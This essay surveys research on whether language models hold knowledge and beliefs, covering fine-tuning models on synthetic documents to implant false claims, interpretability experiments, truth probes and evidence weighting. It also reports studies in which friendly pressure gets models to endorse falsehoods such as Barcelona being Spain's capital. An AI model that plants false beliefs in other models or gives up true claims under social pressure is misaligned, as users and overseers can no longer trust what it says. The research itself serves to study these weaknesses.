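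Slocum and colleagues next tested whether the models would keep the claim when challenged. They told the models that someone had just fine-tuned them on something false, and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The models with the claim in their context often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and often tried to persuade the opposing model.

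Training on documents worked well for plausible claims, such as invented news events, but much less well for claims that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The wording of the task affected which law the model used, so the false law had not simply replaced the true one.

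When Ben, who learned Evans's names and predicates separately, finds out that "bald" means "tall", many of his answers change. Training on documents comes closer to this than direct editing does, because one change affects many of the model's answers. But Ben needs to be told only once, whereas the model read 40,000 documents based on a description that already included some of the claim's implications. Some of its more distant conclusions may have come straight from those documents. Slocum and colleagues found that models used a claim much more broadly after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases of the same description. This could be because variety helps a model connect facts, or because varied documents spell out more of the connections.

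### Swapping Texas for California

The clearest evidence of reusable parts comes from a different intervention, which changes a model's computation during a single answer but not its parameters. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the researchers' company, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

The individual numbers inside a language model are hard to interpret because most of them have several unrelated functions. So Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which are active only when the text concerns one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They used the copy to work out how the model might be producing an answer and then tested this on the model itself:

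1. They gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin".
2. In the copy, they traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. Together, these led to "Austin".
3. They suppressed one group of features at a time in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it produce words that were not capitals.
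4. They replaced Dallas with Oakland in the text and found the features for California.
5. They went back to the Dallas text, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento", which is the capital of California.

A model that had only memorised "Austin" as the ending of this sentence would not be expected to output "Sacramento" in the last step. Evans's Ben can combine any name with any predicate, and similarly, the part of the model that handles capitals worked with a different state. The California features came from another sentence, so the model must use some of the same components for both sentences. This fits Davies's prediction that revising a shared component changes the answer in the appropriate way.

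The experiment does not test Evans's main prediction, that many answers change together. Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California while the model was answering one question about Dallas. To test the prediction, they would also have to ask for the state's governor, largest city and neighbours, and check whether all of these answers changed to California's. The model also learned nothing new, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning one fact about Texas would improve its answers to other questions.

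Lindsey and colleagues found that the model answered this question partly through the two steps and partly through a shortcut from the question to the answer, which might come from having seen similar sentences in training. A single answer can therefore draw on both connected facts and something closer to a stored response.

It is hard to say how common such connected routes are, because the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. They describe their examples as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts. Their findings about Texas are compatible with most of a model's facts being isolated.

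### Defining a concept but misapplying it

Facts about Dallas and Austin are fairly simple, but a concept such as rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy involves a rule that applies to many cases, including new ones. We would expect a model that can state the rule to use it too.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that language models often explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built.

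Their argument begins with exams. A teacher can test whether a student understands haikus with a few questions because people misunderstand haikus in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the usual pattern is 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way. Let $f$ be a person's way of sorting examples into right and wrong uses of a concept, and let $f^*$ be the correct way. A good exam is a small set of questions $S$ such that, for every $f$ that people actually have,

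$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

If a person answers every exam question about a concept correctly, they have understood it. But a language model might misunderstand the concept in ways people never do, so it could pass the exam and still get other examples wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call each of those examples a potemkin.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time at editing one. They did better at deciding whether something was an example, getting about 27.5% of these questions wrong. The reported failure rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the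 error rate so that guessing would score 1.

People who can define a concept also misapply it sometimes, especially in psychology. Some of the questions were about whether Reddit users' accounts of their problems showed particular biases, and the answers seem open to dispute even though experts supplied them. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concepts would not make. Scores from people on the same questions would be more convincing, since a few striking examples don't show how often people misapply the concepts.

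A second test avoids some of this difficulty because it needs no outside experts. Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. In a separate conversation, they showed the model what it had written and asked whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini about 1.5%.

A child who memorised $7 \times 8$ as 54 makes wrong but consistent calculations, because they all use the same memorised answer. If GPT-4o had one mistaken notion of slant rhyme, it should make the same mistake when writing examples and when judging them. It contradicts itself instead, which suggests that, for some concepts, the two tasks rely on different information or use the same information differently.

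### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model could also make accurate predictions about a subject without learning the principle that explains them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this in planetary motion. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a law of gravity that applies to much else besides:

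$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between a planet and the sun, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It has the same design as a language model but was trained on coordinates instead of text. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

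They then fine-tuned it to predict forces. If the model had been using something like Newton's law to predict positions, it should have needed only a few examples. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and one, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, didn't depend on distance.

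The model would have had trouble working out a planet's mass from positions, because the mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. A comparison model that did recover Newton's law was given the masses directly. But the distance to the sun can be calculated from the positions, so the missing masses don't explain why none of the formulas included the inverse square of the distance.

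Vafa and colleagues found a hint of what such models learn instead by training others on Othello games. These models read lists of moves and learned to predict legal next moves well. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It seems to have tracked as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. Similarly, a model that predicts planets' positions doesn't need to represent forces if it has learned something like Kepler's ellipses.

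A language model might do better with gravity, since its training text includes explanations of Newton's law as well as data that obey it. The orbit experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model understands gravity. But it shows that a model can make excellent predictions with a poor grasp of the underlying principle, which matters for subjects where the training data contain many examples and few explanations.

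### Why the results differ

Some of these results seem to conflict because the researchers tested different kinds of connection. GPT-J can use the same mechanism to answer every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, as Budding argues, without linking the tower's city to its country. It would then have tacit knowledge of the tower's location but lack some of the inferences that, for Brandom, make up the concept. Cohen and colleagues' models did best with other names for the same person and worse with logical consequences, roughly as we would expect if links within a fact are more common than links between facts.

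Facts in the same model also differ in how well they are connected. Given a celebrity's parent, GPT-4 could name the celebrity for a third of the pairs. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the training text mentions the celebrity first much more often than the parent. Texas and its capital presumably appear together in many kinds of sentences, so training is more likely to produce parts of the model that can be used in many of them. Neither Mary Lee Pfeiffer nor Austin is typical of everything a model has learned.

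Training affects how connected a model's facts are. Training on texts in both directions helps with reversal, and training on thousands of varied documents connects a new claim to more other facts than editing one fact at a time does. These comparisons are better evidence than comparisons between separate studies, because the researchers changed the training and kept the test the same. But the orbit and Othello experiments suggest that a model may not learn a connection that would be useful elsewhere if it can predict its training data well enough without it.

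A model can also make up for missing connections by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written that Dallas is in Texas, it can use that in later steps. This works only if the model can recall the fact. When someone asks for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the model has to produce the name Tom Cruise before it can write down who his mother is. It could list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it found a match, but that would be a slow way to retrieve a fact it already stores.

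Mancoridis and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether written reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, contradicted itself about its own examples 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which normally answers directly. But R1 was no better than V3 at producing examples of concepts it could define, and it was worse at editing them, failing 52% of the time compared with 36% for V3.

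## Can a language model have justified beliefs?

On the traditional account, knowing that platypuses are mammals requires believing it and having a justification for that belief. A language model could lack either one. Nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes its facts, even if good cross-references connect them.

### Beliefs and a shared world

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a simple chatbot has no beliefs in the full sense, because it can't check its words against anything outside the conversation. Its model contains knowledge only as an encyclopedia does. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi, and a chatbot gives her the same answer. Shanahan doesn't mind if Alice says they both knew, since people also say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, and nobody is misled. But he holds that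 only Bob really has a belief, because Bob can look at a map or ask someone who knows the region, and change his mind if he was wrong.

Shanahan objects that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them suitably when evidence arrives from that world. He means this to apply to the system's general abilities, not to each belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) raises the difficulty that many strict definitions of belief also exclude beliefs that real people hold. A football fan, for example, may refuse to accept any evidence that his team is mediocre. Shanahan can still say that the fan believes his team is the best, because the fan revises plenty of other beliefs.

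Shanahan also argued that the mechanisms inside a language model can't be sensitive to truth, since the model only predicts which words are likely to come next. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply that this is a mistake, because tracking the truth might be a good way to predict text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare language models with people, who track the truth in at least some areas even though evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, not for believing truths.

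This seems right, but it doesn't give a model any way to check a statement against the world, so the condition about revising beliefs still stands. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and never meant that chatbots are "just" predictors or that no such system could have beliefs. He thinks the word fits most naturally when someone finds something out and acts differently as a result. For instance, a person can go and see whether a pot is full of water, but a simple chatbot can't.

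Many chatbots can now search the web and run programs. Shanahan had considered a system that regularly consulted Wikipedia and edited its model's parameters to keep them accurate. He accepted that the case for speaking of belief is stronger here, but only for the whole system, because the model inside it still just predicts text. He also thought the system would still be very unlike Alice, who belongs to a community of people who share a world and talk about it. In 2024 he wrote that the word "belief" needs gradually less caution as a system becomes able to take in images, fetch web pages, run code and eventually control a robot.

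Tools therefore answer much of the objection. Suppose a chatbot says that a museum opens on Mondays, checks the museum's website, finds that it doesn't and corrects itself. It has revised what it said because of evidence from outside the conversation. However, the correction exists only in the context and doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next conversation starts without it unless the system has stored a note. Shanahan also requires the revision to be appropriate, and researchers can measure whether models change their confidence by the right amount.

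### Reading "true" and "false" from inside a model

We can't find out what a model believes just by asking it, because training may have favoured a different answer from the one its internal workings support. Researchers have therefore tried to read beliefs from a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. They do this with a probe, a small separate program that they train as follows:

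1. They collect statements that are clearly true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and label each one.
2. They run each statement through the language model and record the activations for its last word at one of the later layers. By then, attention has added information from the rest of the sentence.
3. They give the probe only these numbers and adjust the probe's own parameters until it outputs a number near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
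4. They test the probe on statements about a subject that was not in its training data.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported good results with this method in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated it on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. Their best probes, trained on other subjects, correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about science. They negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes correctly classified 37% to 41% of these, compared with about half expected from guessing.

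A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, so it would have scored about 18%. The real probes did better, but they clearly weren't detecting truth. After Levinstein and Herrmann added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to 53–60%.

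They also tested a method that Collin Burns and colleagues had published in 2022, which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers pair each statement $x^+$ with its negation $x^-$ and train the probe, whose output is $p$, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to nearly 1. The second is small when at least one output is close to 0, which discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for every sentence. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. The hope is that a probe that sorts the sentences this way has found the model's own distinction between true and false.

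In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes had very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, about as good as guessing. At the model's last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, although about half of each group were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not". Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations for each group of sentences, but that didn't work on these sentences.

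Better training data could fix the trouble with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a probe could still learn to detect whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" rather than just true. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most settled truths are also widely believed and easy to look up, so such a probe would do very well on them. It would be least helpful on disputed statements, where people most want to know what the model thinks. Logic can't separate the two properties either, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, also equals 1.

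Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe might extract accurate information from activations that the model uses in some other way, or doesn't use at all.

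In later work, Slocum and colleagues also used probes on the false claims they had implanted. The probes could distinguish the model's genuine knowledge from implanted claims that contradicted basic science, and these claims had also held up badly under challenge. So the probes seem to have detected something that mattered for behaviour, but it may have been how strange the claim was rather than whether the model took it to be true.

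### Conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to the failures by asking what a probe ought to be looking for. They set out four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** What researchers read from the representation should mostly be true, on subjects where they know the answers and would expect the model to know them too. "Paris is in France" is a suitable test, while "humans have free will" is not.
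- **Coherence.** The representation should roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, work for sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not", and give the same result when only the wording changes. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the representation should work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on plants.
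- **Use.** The model should use the representation as a belief when it works out what to write. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the advice should get worse.

Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone and Burns and colleagues on a form of coherence, but both methods found something other than truth. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went further by testing whether the model used its apparent representation of truth. They altered the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true and checked whether the model's judgement of the statement changed. But they found that a model could represent truth differently in ordinary and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

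These conditions are meant for identifying beliefs in a model's internal representations. Many philosophers think a person's beliefs depend on how she is disposed to act, whatever is going on inside her head. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside because a language model's behaviour is limited, while researchers can inspect and change every number it computes. They accept that a model might track the truth piecemeal and so fail the uniformity condition. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read them from a single representation.

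None of the four conditions is about change over time. People's beliefs mostly stay the same from one day to the next, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require similar stability of a model during a conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested for this stability in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They chose five claims that people rarely give up, such as that $2 + 2 = 4$ and that the Moon landings took place. Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressured the model without giving specific evidence against the true claim.

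Sokol and colleagues got some models to agree that they were the user's friends and that friends trust each other. Those models then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Across the models and claims they tested, the researchers found conversations in which a model either endorsed the falsehood or withdrew its judgement, though some of the newer models took longer to do so. They were searching for ways to make models give in, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. It does count against the idea that these models revise their claims only in response to evidence, since being friends with the user isn't evidence about Spain's capital.

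### Losing the source of a claim

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but decided that reasonableness would be too hard to test. A representation could therefore meet all four of their conditions without being justified. Kelly, in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, argues that nothing a language model produces from its parameters alone could have the right connection to evidence.

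The argument starts from the idea that training compresses text by keeping patterns that recur across many documents. The form of a citation and the way experts qualify their claims recur millions of times, but the link between a particular citation and what its source found is specific to that source. Training therefore preserves the style of well-supported writing and loses the link from each claim to its evidence. A model writes "Smith (2019) shows" because the words fit the context, whereas a scholar who writes it has read Smith, judged what the work supports and cited it for that reason, and could retrace those steps.

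Kelly accepts that larger models will be more accurate and better calibrated, but holds that this can't restore the link between their claims and the evidence. A larger model gets better at the same process, which never goes from evidence to claim. Its more convincing citations may even make the problem harder to notice.

Part of this argument is weak, because a fact about one source can recur in many texts. Many texts mention that Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963, and a model can learn this the same way it learns where the Eiffel Tower is. So training can preserve what a particular source says, at least for famous sources. Kelly's better point is that even if the citation is right, the model didn't judge the source and then decide to rely on it. In the first stage of training, the loss function rewards predicting the next token whether or not the text is well supported.

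Retrieval changes the situation, because a system that fetches a document has the source in its context. Kelly replies that any link to evidence then comes from the retrieval component, and that the language model itself is unchanged. This reply resembles Shanahan's distinction between a model and the system around it, and it matters less to someone who uses the whole system. If the answer changes suitably when we alter the document, it depends on that document. On the dispositional account, basing depends on whether someone would drop a belief if they lost their reason for it, so this dependence is the connection between belief and evidence that we were looking for.

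Reliabilists wouldn't require the link, since they care only about how reliable the process that produces a belief is. A reliabilist could agree with everything Kelly says about training and still hold that a model's beliefs about capital cities are justified, provided that it has beliefs and is nearly always right about capitals.

Reliabilists have difficulty deciding which process to assess. The same parameters might produce excellent answers about capitals and poor ones about the findings of obscure papers. If we treat the production of all these answers as one process, the model's errors about obscure papers count against its belief that Paris is the capital of France. If we divide the process too finely, each answer has its own process, which counts as perfectly reliable whenever the answer happens to be right. Assessing each subject separately is a sensible compromise, but reliabilism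 itself provides no rule for separating them.

People, too, rarely remember why they came to believe something, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out in *Change in View* (1986). Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia couldn't say which book or teacher they learned it from. If a belief were justified only while its holder could recall the grounds for it, hardly anyone would be justified in believing much, which Harman thought absurd.

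So a missing link to the source can't be enough to make a belief unjustified. One could reply that people assess their sources when they first learn something and only forget them later, whereas a model never assessed them. This is partly true, but a child who learns the capitals at school doesn't check them either, though the child does learn to trust teachers more than playground rumours. Researchers would have to test whether training gives a model a similar preference for reliable text, because Kelly's argument from the nature of compression doesn't settle it.

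Forgetting the source of a belief still makes the belief harder to correct. Suppose a journal retracts Smith's paper because the data were invented. A scholar who kept notes knows which of her conclusions to reconsider. Someone who remembers the conclusion but not its source will probably go on believing it, and a model that has learned the claim without its source is in the same position. Even if the model is given a report of the retraction, it may not connect the report with the claim.

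### Is a model's answer testimony?

People learn much of what they know from what others tell them. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that text from a language model can't pass on knowledge in this way. When a person asserts something, she implies that she has good reason to believe it. She also stakes some of her reputation on it, and people can ask her what she meant or how she knows. According to the essay, no one vouches for a model's text or can answer such questions about it.

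In one of the essay's examples, David thinks that Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on what Eve told them, David has only one source, and he can discover this by asking them. If he instead reads a model's summary of what people generally say about Alice, he can't find this out, because the summary presents a consensus without its sources.

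One reader replied by comparing language models with players in a live-action role-playing game. Players speak in character and don't mean what they say, yet in one game the characters worked together and actually solved a logic puzzle. Text without a sincere speaker can therefore contain real reasoning. This is a fair point about what models may be able to do, but it doesn't show that anyone vouches for the result.

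A more direct reply is that people learn a great deal from things that make no assertions. A thermometer's reading, for example, is good evidence of the temperature if the thermometer has been accurate before. Someone could similarly record how often a model is right about medieval history and trust its answers on that subject to that extent. She would be treating the answers as evidence rather than as testimony. This would give her a justified belief, but it wouldn't show that the model has one.

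### Did Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals?

Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3 about platypuses in order to compare five definitions of knowledge. Several of these depend on how strictly one defines belief. Write $B(p)$ for a model's having high confidence in a proposition $p$ compared with its alternatives. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is just true belief, but he thinks that nobody can have a belief in isolation. Fierro and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of belief, $B^+(p)$, which requires three things:

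- $B(p)$, so the model is confident that $p$ is true;
- $B(q)$ for every $q$ that follows from $p$;
- no $q$ such that $B(q)$ and $q$ implies that $p$ is false.

Llama-3 fails the last requirement because its answers about eggs conflict. People would fail this definition all the time, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The table gives all five definitions and how the philosophers and computer scientists in Fierro and colleagues' survey rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. It counts 1 and 2 as disagreeing and 4 and 5 as agreeing.

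| To know $p$, a model must have | Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals? | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true belief in the strict sense | No, because its answers conflict | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| A true belief and a justification for it | Yes, because it gave a sound explanation | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A true belief caused only by aiming at the truth | Unclear, since there is no agreed test | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
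| $p$ in its store of knowledge | Yes, if the store includes whatever it says | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| A true belief that probably leads to other true beliefs on relevant matters | Yes, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Fierro and colleagues are generous in counting the model's answer as justified. When they asked it to explain the answer step by step, it listed features that platypuses share with mammals and added that they are mammals even though they lack some of the usual features. This is a good explanation, but the model gave it on request and may not have based its answer on it, just as Ingrid could have recited the crime figures she had ignored. To show that the answer was based on these reasons, researchers would have to change what the model represents about fur or milk and see whether it still called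 platypuses mammals.

Reliabilists would need to know how often Llama-3 is right about similar questions, such as whether bats or dolphins are mammals. On the tracking account, it matters whether the model would still have called platypuses mammals if they weren't. It probably wouldn't have, because zoologists would have classified them differently and the training text would have reflected that. A model could pass this test without reasoning about animals, as long as its training text tracked the facts. It would fail on popular myths, which people repeat whether or not they are true.

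The survey suggests that views about language models don't simply follow from views about knowledge. Most philosophers and most computer scientists liked the definition based on aiming at the truth, and both groups leaned towards the one based on justification, but they still disagreed about whether models know anything in practice. When Fierro and colleagues asked whether language models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers said yes and 33% said no, compared with 55% and 21% of the computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists ruled out knowledge in non-human entities altogether, though the question didn't exclude animals.

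These percentages come from about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so a few different answers could change them noticeably. The survey's wording may also have affected the results. It didn't mention that believing something in the strict sense means believing everything that follows from it. It also used the word "useful" to describe the definition based on prediction, and Fierro and colleagues suspect this word misled some people.

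### A separate concept for language models

The survey also asked whether knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans. Among the philosophers, 33% said yes and 30% said no. Among the computer scientists, 44% said yes and 34% said no. The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a distinct concept of knowledge for language models. Such a concept would allow people to say that a model knows something in its own way, without claiming that it has beliefs like a person's.

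In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) also introduce a separate term for what models produce, "knowledgeS", where the S stands for "simulated", but they use it to mark what models lack. They understand belief as a mental state in which someone takes a proposition to be true. They argue that machines have no mental states, and so have neither beliefs nor justification, and that attributing human knowledge to a language model is a category mistake.

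Krzanowski and Lipińska's argument depends heavily on its starting assumptions. They observe that theories of knowledge usually treat knowledge as belonging to human agents, and they adopt a definition of belief that only humans and some animals can satisfy. Someone who defines belief by its role in guiding behaviour, as Herrmann and Levinstein do, would want to investigate whether anything in a model plays that role. Krzanowski and Lipińska also acknowledge that reliabilism could allow machines to have knowledge, but they confine their argument to justified true belief.

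A separate concept would be most useful if it helped us tell a model's good answers from its bad ones. "KnowledgeS" doesn't do this, because it covers any structured text that a model produces in response to a complex task, including a fluent essay arguing that platypuses are birds. A better concept might require the answer to be true, to come from a process that is reliable on that subject, and to change when the evidence changes. Researchers could test for all three without first deciding whether the model has a mind. But reliabilists and defenders of the tracking account already apply similar concepts to people, so it isn't obvious that language models need one of their own.

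## Does a model's confidence change as the evidence requires?

A coin has some fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and before any tosses every chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should give heads on the next toss a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Priya has seen one head in two tosses and Tom has seen 20 heads in 40, so each of them should say 0.5. They then watch 16 more tosses together, and 12 land heads. Priya has now seen 13 heads in 18 tosses and Tom 32 in 56, so their new predictions should be

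$$\text{Priya: } \frac{14}{20} = 0.70 \qquad \text{Tom: } \frac{33}{58} \approx 0.57$$

Tom's prediction changes less because he had already seen more tosses. It has more evidential weight, which is how firmly someone holds a prediction, measured as the number of new observations it is worth. Priya's prediction was worth 2 observations and Tom's 40. Both predictions were 0.5, so nobody could have seen this difference from the predictions alone. To find out whether a language model takes account of how much evidence it has, researchers therefore have to give it more evidence and see how far its prediction moves.

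### The same 64 tosses in two forms

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Answer, Different Future* with nine open models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging in size from 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model up to 64 coin tosses, either as a record that listed every outcome in order as a string of Hs and Ts, or as a summary that gave only the numbers of heads and tails. If the coin's chance of heads is fixed, the order of the tosses is irrelevant, so the record and the summary should have the same effect.

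The model then answered one of two questions with a number, without any written reasoning. One question was how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and the other was how probable heads was on the next toss, as a percentage. These should get the same number too. Li and colleagues asked each question with only the old tosses in the context, and asked it again after adding 16 new tosses, of which 25% or 75% were heads. They varied the proportion of heads among the old tosses and fitted this equation to the answers:

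$$p = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction after the new tosses, $\pi$ is the proportion of heads among the old tosses, $\kappa$ is the proportion among the new ones, and $c$ is a constant. The number $a$ measures how much the prediction still depends on the old tosses, and $S$ measures how much it depends on the new ones. If there are $m$ new tosses, the weight of the old evidence is

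$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly would have $a = 64/82$ and $S = 16/82$ after 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. (The total is 82 because the starting assumption about the coin counts as two extra tosses.) Dividing $a$ by $S$ gives 4, so the old tosses would have four times as much influence as the 16 new ones, or as much as 64 tosses. The division also corrects for a model that keeps all its answers too close to 50%, because that shrinks both numbers by the same factor.

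The table shows what 64 tosses were worth to each model. Every entry should be 64.

| Model | Next 100 tosses, from record | Next 100 tosses, from summary | Next toss, from record | Next toss, from summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | too few usable answers | too few usable answers | 24 | 13 |
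| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The values range from 20 to 53 for records and from 9 to 151 for summaries. The 397-billion-parameter model was no closer to 64 than the 8-billion-parameter ones. Llama's 25 means little because its answer to that question hardly depended on the record, but the other figures show real errors in both directions. A model that treats 64 tosses as 20 changes its view too much when it gets new evidence, and one that treats them as 151 changes it too little.

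In a simpler comparison that doesn't need the equation, Li and colleagues picked cases in which a model gave almost the same next-toss prediction from a record of 64 tosses as from a summary of 64, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, which the researchers ran on their own machines, the prediction from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the prediction from the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the prediction from the record moved 2.5 times as far. The two predictions moved by about the same amount only in Qwen3-32B, which still gave the summary five times the weight of the record when asked about the next 100 tosses.

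Small changes in layout also affected how much the models responded to new evidence. The probability a model gave to "H" as the next letter should have changed by 0.20 times the change in the proportion of heads among the 16 new tosses. When those tosses were on their own line, both models overreacted, with multipliers of 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 for Qwen3-8B. When the same tosses continued the line of the old record, the models barely responded, with multipliers of 0.00 and 0.08.

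These errors matter outside coin tossing because developers often save space by replacing a long conversation with a summary. The model may give the same answer from the summary as from the full conversation, but then respond quite differently to the next piece of evidence. Li and colleagues point out that a standard correction can't fix this, since summaries make some models more resistant to new evidence and others less.

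### An answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues suggest that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it. Tom remembers watching 40 tosses, and he can draw on that memory whatever anyone asks him. On their account, the model keeps no such count. It rereads the text each time it answers, and the weight of its prediction is whatever it recovers from that reading. What it recovers changes with the question and with how the evidence is laid out.

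They tested this account by interfering with the re-reading. They let Llama-3.1-8B process a record of 64 tosses and then stopped all later tokens from attending to the first 48. The model had computed its numbers for the last 16 tosses while it could still attend to the first 48, so those numbers could have contained a running count. After the intervention, the prediction depended on the record only 34% as much as before, and its weight fell to 29% of the earlier value, so it seems the numbers mostly didn't contain such a count.

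They also altered the activations directly so that the model answered as if it had read a record with more heads, without changing the text. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of this effect remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, whereas real records kept 42% and 43% of theirs. An equally long paragraph about a town library, with no tosses in it, left the altered answer in place. This fits the idea that the altered answer had no evidence behind it for the model to go back to.

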